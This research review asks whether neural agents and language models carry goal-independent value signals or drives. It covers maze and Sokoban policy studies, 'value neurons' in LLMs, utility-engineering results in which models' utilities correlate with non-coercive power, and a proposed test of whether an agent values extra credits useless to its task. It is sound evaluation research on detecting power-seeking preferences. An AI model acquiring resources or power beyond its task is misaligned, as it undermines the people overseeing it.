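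The best-known evidence comes from a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined about 5,000 mazes with a square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would.

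One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after controlling for the number of steps. If the agent planned its route, only the number of steps would affect its choice, since it can't walk through walls. So the network seems to go toward the cheese partly because the cheese is visually close, much like a reflex.

Other results from the same network are evidence against fixed reflexes. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer, whose activity marks the position of the cheese. When they replaced this activity with activity from a maze that had its cheese somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. At least some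 of its behaviour therefore depends on an internal marker that a researcher can move. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* describes a network trained on a game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open the way to a gem. In a test maze without locks, where the keys were useless, the network went to the blue key first 93% of the time. It might have learned to seek keys, or it might have been following the old order. The network uses the same channels for different targets, at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key first in 94% of runs.

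That result is a warning for anyone who amplifies a supposed goal-independent signal. Activations in this network normally rise as the agent collects its targets, so the added amount probably changed the agent's target by imitating a later stage of the game, not by making anything more valuable to the agent. According to the write-up, such edits may also work by a route that the network doesn't normally use.

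Some trained agents do plan. In the Sokoban agent, Bush and colleagues found that the predicted moves and pushes form connected paths from boxes to targets, and that the agent drops a route when it finds the route blocked. The researchers could steer the agent's behaviour by editing these plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that replacing the network's final layers with probes let it handle puzzles larger than the ones it had trained on. These studies refute the claim that agents of this kind have only reflexes, but they don't show whether such agents have a standing preference, because neither agent received a variety of goals.

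Some defenders of value functions reply that a value function can describe an agent well even if the agent doesn't store one, as long as the agent's choices are consistent with it, just as a moving object has momentum without storing it. The maze network, for example, might act as if it gained value from being near the corner and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, with later rewards discounted. Critics answer that one can nearly always find such a function after the fact, and that it should be judged by whether it predicts behaviour in new mazes. This seems right, and it also applies to drives. A tester who has inferred a value function from one set of mazes should use it to predict the agent's choices in another.

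The objection is strongest against tests that examine only the critic. An actor could have a standing preference without computing any values, and the tester can look for one by moving the fuel to the other side of the maze. If the agent turns towards the fuel's new location when fuel is useless for the current goal, it has something closer to a drive than a habit, even if the mechanism is a set of reflexes.

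## Do language models carry a value signal shared across tasks?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its goal usually comes from the prompt, the text a user or developer gives it at the start. If we treat the text so far as the state s, the next token as the action, and the request in the prompt as the goal g, we can ask the same question about V(s,g) as for any other agent.

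"Shared value signal" could refer to two different findings. One is a shared code, a place in the network that tracks how well the current task is going, whatever the task is. The other is a shared preference, meaning that the model favors one kind of thing, such as money or computing power, in every task. Only a shared preference is relevant to whether the model has a drive.

Suppose a network on the small map stores the value of the agent's present state as a single number, always in the same place. Both the perfect agent and the agent with the private bonus could have this shared code, but only the second has a drive. To tell them apart, we would have to read the number at H when the goal is D and know that it should be 0.

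### A code for being on track

The most detailed evidence for a shared code comes from Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou's *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026). They define the value of a half-written answer as the probability that the model will go on to complete it correctly. They looked for this value by training a probe on the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. The probe is a small neural network modelled on one in *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) that estimates how difficult a model will find a question.

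The researchers trained their probe by temporal differences, a method in which each estimate learns from the one after it. If V(sₜ) is the probe's estimate after t tokens, training reduces the square of

γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

at every step. At the end of the answer, it reduces the square of r − V instead, where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The final result therefore works its way back to earlier tokens. (The discount γ is 0.99999, so it hardly matters.) Xu and colleagues chose this method because a probe that predicts the final result directly can rely on fixed features of the question.

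They then removed the probe's inputs one group at a time, starting with the hidden-state coordinates that had the smallest weights. The probe's predictions stayed about as good with less than 1% of the coordinates left. They call these remaining coordinates value neurons.

Before a model has written anything, its value neurons predict only modestly well whether it will answer a question correctly. They score a question it will get right above one it will get wrong about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions, compared with 50% for guessing and 62% for question length alone. For the smallest model, length predicted better than the value neurons on both sets. The signal is stronger at the end of a finished answer, where the figure mostly stayed above 80% on another set of maths problems.

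Setting the value neurons to zero did far more damage than these figures might suggest. The unmodified model solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a standard maths test. This is its accuracy after the researchers zeroed 1% of the coordinates in a single layer:

| Coordinates set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
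| Random choice | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Choice by a standard pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 also lowered accuracy on school maths from 93.0% to 52.8% and on science questions from 82.2% to 66.2%, but barely changed it on two tests of factual recall. Xu and colleagues suggest that the value neurons may therefore be specific to reward. But a model can also be right or wrong about a fact, so a general signal of success should matter for recall too. The result is equally consistent with the model needing these neurons for multi-step reasoning.

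Another possible explanation is that some coordinates of a hidden state have very large activations, and zeroing them can disrupt a network whatever they represent. Xu and colleagues tested four ways of choosing such coordinates in layer 2. The most damaging lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. However, zeroing the value neurons did the most damage in layers 3 and 5, and in layer 3 the standard pruning method also lowered accuracy by 27 points. The researchers still list large activations as a possible confound, and they leave open whether a probe trained on different answers would select the same coordinates. They call their interventions preliminary and say an independent replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of the results.

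Value neurons occupy partly the same positions across tasks and models. The sets for school maths, competition maths and science questions overlapped more than chance would predict. Xu and colleagues also compared a base model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. When each model's set contained 1% of the coordinates, the coordinates in both sets made up 28% of those in at least one, compared with 0.5% for random sets. About 44% of the base model's value neurons were therefore still value neurons after the training. Much of the value signal thus seems to exist before reinforcement learning.

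A second probe predicted changes in value from one paragraph to the next. It relies on coordinates that Xu and colleagues call dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. Its predictions correlated with the estimated changes at only 0.28, averaged over layers. Even so, three models solved 72.3% of the maths problems on average when the probe was used to choose among four possible next paragraphs at each step, against 66.1% when the choice was random.

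### Why this is not a preference

All these experiments concern progress towards a correct answer. None tested whether a model's value neurons respond to extra money, time or computing power that is useless for the task.

The experiments also provide no way to average a state's value over goals. On the small map, the agent can be in H whether its goal is A or D. But a half-finished algebra solution belongs to one problem, and the model is never in that state while answering a science question. The value neurons show that different entries of V(s,g) may use the same coordinates, but they don't show which states have high values for many goals.

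Another difficulty is that Xu and colleagues fitted the probe to whether answers were correct, so it learns to predict success even if the model has some other preference. If we trained such a probe on the agent with the private bonus, using its actual returns from H, the probe would learn to output 0 for goal D, removing the excess we were looking for. A critic is different because its output is the agent's own estimate.

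The damage from zeroing value neurons also doesn't suggest a drive. The agent on the map can reach its goals just as well without its private bonus, but a language model gets much worse at maths without its value neurons, as one would expect if they hold something the model needs for its work.

### Value that the model does not act on

Researchers have looked for similar signals in language-model agents, which act in an environment over many steps. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), for example, describes linear probes that test at each step whether an agent's hidden states distinguish successful runs from failing ones. But the hidden states may contain this information even if the agent doesn't use it.

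*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied three language models in two settings. In one, the model crosses a five-by-five grid and can see only the neighbouring cells. In the other, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a written request, so each request is a new goal. To estimate the value of clicking on a product, the researchers let the model continue 40 times from that click and averaged the rewards. They also trained linear probes to rank the available actions.

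In the grid, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In the shop, the figures were about 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since the researchers trained the probes on correct values but didn't train the models to choose well in these settings. Still, the gap shows that a value that can be decoded from a model does not necessarily drive its choices.

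Pushing the hidden states in the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the agent's choices. Luo and colleagues had more success with changes learned from matched cases, such as two views of the grid that differ only in whether one cell is blocked. When they used the probe to determine when to apply such changes, one model's average reward in the shop rose from 0.36 to 0.45.

The probe for the shop worked across many requests, which is further evidence for a shared code. But Luo and colleagues compared different actions under the same request. To find a shared preference, they would have needed to compare the same situations under different requests.

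### Preferences without a goal

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure what language models value. The researchers drew pairs from 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers asked most questions ten times and in both orders, because models with no clear preference often give the same letter whichever option it stands for.

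From these answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The model's probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of ½, the model should choose x 84% of the time. Such utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

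Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict these utilities from a model's activations while it read a single outcome. In large models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted to the answers alone. Because the probes learned from the model's choices rather than its success at a task, they could detect a preference that no task justifies. If the choices reflect real preferences, these probes are better suited to searching for a drive than those of Xu and colleagues.

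#### Are the outcomes valued as means?

A model might rate an outcome highly only because of what it leads to. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final ones. Suppose the good ending has a utility of 1 and the bad ending −1. If one starting state leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time, their values as means are

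0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

The researchers assigned rewards to the two endings, choosing the values that best reproduced the model's utilities for all four states. The fit improved with model size. It was much worse when they used unrealistic probabilities, such as ones where hard work *reduced* the chance of a promotion. So larger models seem to value some states for what is likely to follow.

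The part of a utility that this fit fails to explain resembles the excess in a trained critic. If a model gave the first starting state a utility of 0.7, the extra 0.3 might reflect a liking for that state itself. Mazeika and colleagues report the overall size of the misfit, but not whether states with more resources or power tend to get higher utilities than the fit predicts.

They did examine power separately, by rating how much personal power each outcome would give an AI. Models' utilities had a moderate positive correlation with non-coercive power, and this correlation didn't change with model size. More capable models were more averse to coercive power, with some exceptions.

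The moderate correlation could arise even if the models place no value on power itself. The question contained no goal, and an agent that doesn't yet know its goal should prefer states that are good for many goals. Asking again with a goal for which power is useless would better test whether the models have a goal-independent value term that rises with power.

### Do the answers reflect preferences?

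Critics have questioned whether a forced choice between A and B reveals a preference. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries far above lives in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes an experiment on the same countries with two rating scales, only one of which had a neutral midpoint. That scale produced more uniform scores across countries, while a ranking reappeared on the other. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer that they had no preference or that it depended. Such answers made up 48% to 100% of each model's stated preferences.

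Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. If a model always answers A when it is indifferent, asking in both orders correctly gives a 50–50 result. But even then, a model with a very slight preference might choose the same outcome every time, and the fitted utilities would show a large difference.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a different test. A model that prefers x to y should also prefer an improved version of x to y. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. For GPT-5.4 answering without reasoning first, the improvements never made an outcome less popular in only 41% of these comparisons. With reasoning, the figure was 59%. A smaller version of the model did better both times, so coherence did not simply grow with size. (The test is strict, since one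 small dip among seven versions counts as a failure.)

This is a serious objection to the general claim that models have coherent values, but it applies less to resources. Ajayi and colleagues left out the outcomes about power-seeking and self-preservation, which the original study had already graded, as well as outcomes that could improve only in quantity. Mazeika and colleagues often found that a model's utilities for quantities closely followed a smooth curve that rose with the logarithm of the amount.

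Even a coherent preference may have no effect on a model's work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) estimated the utilities that seven models assign to outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and these utilities predicted 94% of the choices held out for testing. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Other language models judged the texts without being told which outcome had been promised.

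Texts that models wrote for an outcome they had ranked highly beat texts they wrote for a low-ranked outcome in 51.2% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, because texts written after a direct appeal to try hard beat texts written from the same prompt without it in 76.8% of comparisons. Promising to fund something harmful made the texts worse. The models therefore responded to some features of the prompt but not to their own rankings. None of the rewards was money or power for the model itself, so models could still have a drive towards those, but Zhou and Ackerman give a good reason not to infer one from stated choices.

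Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence for a shared value signal. In questions that allowed a free answer, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This shows consistency between two ways of asking what a model would choose, but it doesn't show that the preference guides the model's work on an unrelated task.

### Splitting value when the goal is in the prompt

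Adapting the additive split to language models requires a list of goals, pairs of situations that differ only in resources, and an estimate of the correct value for each combination of goal and situation.

Suppose an agent can spend credits on web searches. A tester writes prompts for many goals, including some for which searching is useless, such as translating a paragraph. Each prompt has a poor version with 10 credits and a rich version with 100, and the two are otherwise identical. Both versions state that the credits expire when the task ends, because otherwise the agent could sensibly want them for later tasks.

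The correct value is the agent's actual chance of success, which the tester can estimate by running the agent many times from each situation. With 40 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference in success rates can be as high as 0.11, which is too large to detect a slight preference in one pair. Averaging over 100 pairs reduces the standard error to about 0.01.

The model's own valuation is harder to obtain. A probe trained on success rates would learn to correct any excess in that valuation, so the tester should use the model's choices. The tester puts the goal in the prompt and asks the model which of two situations it would rather be in, allowing it to answer that it doesn't matter. The options include certain success and certain failure, whose utilities the tester sets to 1 and 0 to put utilities on the same scale as success rates. The tester can then train a linear probe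 to predict these utilities from the activations.

For each goal, the excess is the rich version's lead in utility minus its lead in success rate. These numbers are invented:

| Goal | Gain in success from extra credits | Gain in utility from extra credits | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on recent news | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Fix a bug | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Translate a paragraph | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
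| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The goal-independent term rises by 0.30 with the extra credits, but good planning explains 0.20 of that. The remaining 0.10 may reflect a drive, and it is clearest in the translation task because the credits have no use there.

A tester can average over the goals a small agent met in training, but nobody has a list of those goals for a language model. The excess for a single goal doesn't depend on which other goals are on the list, so the tester should report each goal separately.

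The model might also assign value to the credits because it has misunderstood the task. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) may offer a way to check this. It identifies attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens) whose output represents the next sub-goal of a multi-step coding task. A probe can decode that sub-goal into words before the model starts on it. If a similar probe worked for translation, the tester could use it to confirm that the model was preparing to translate rather than search.

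A larger number in the prompt could itself influence the answer. As a control, the tester can change an irrelevant number, such as the number of unread messages, and see whether the utility changes by as much.

Finally, the tester can let the agent give up a little to collect extra credits while it is translating. The agent might do so only because of a learned association with the word "credits", like the one suggested for the useless key in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. To rule this out, the tester can give the credits an unfamiliar name and explain in the prompt what they buy. An agent that still makes this trade has a preference that the translation task doesn't explain.
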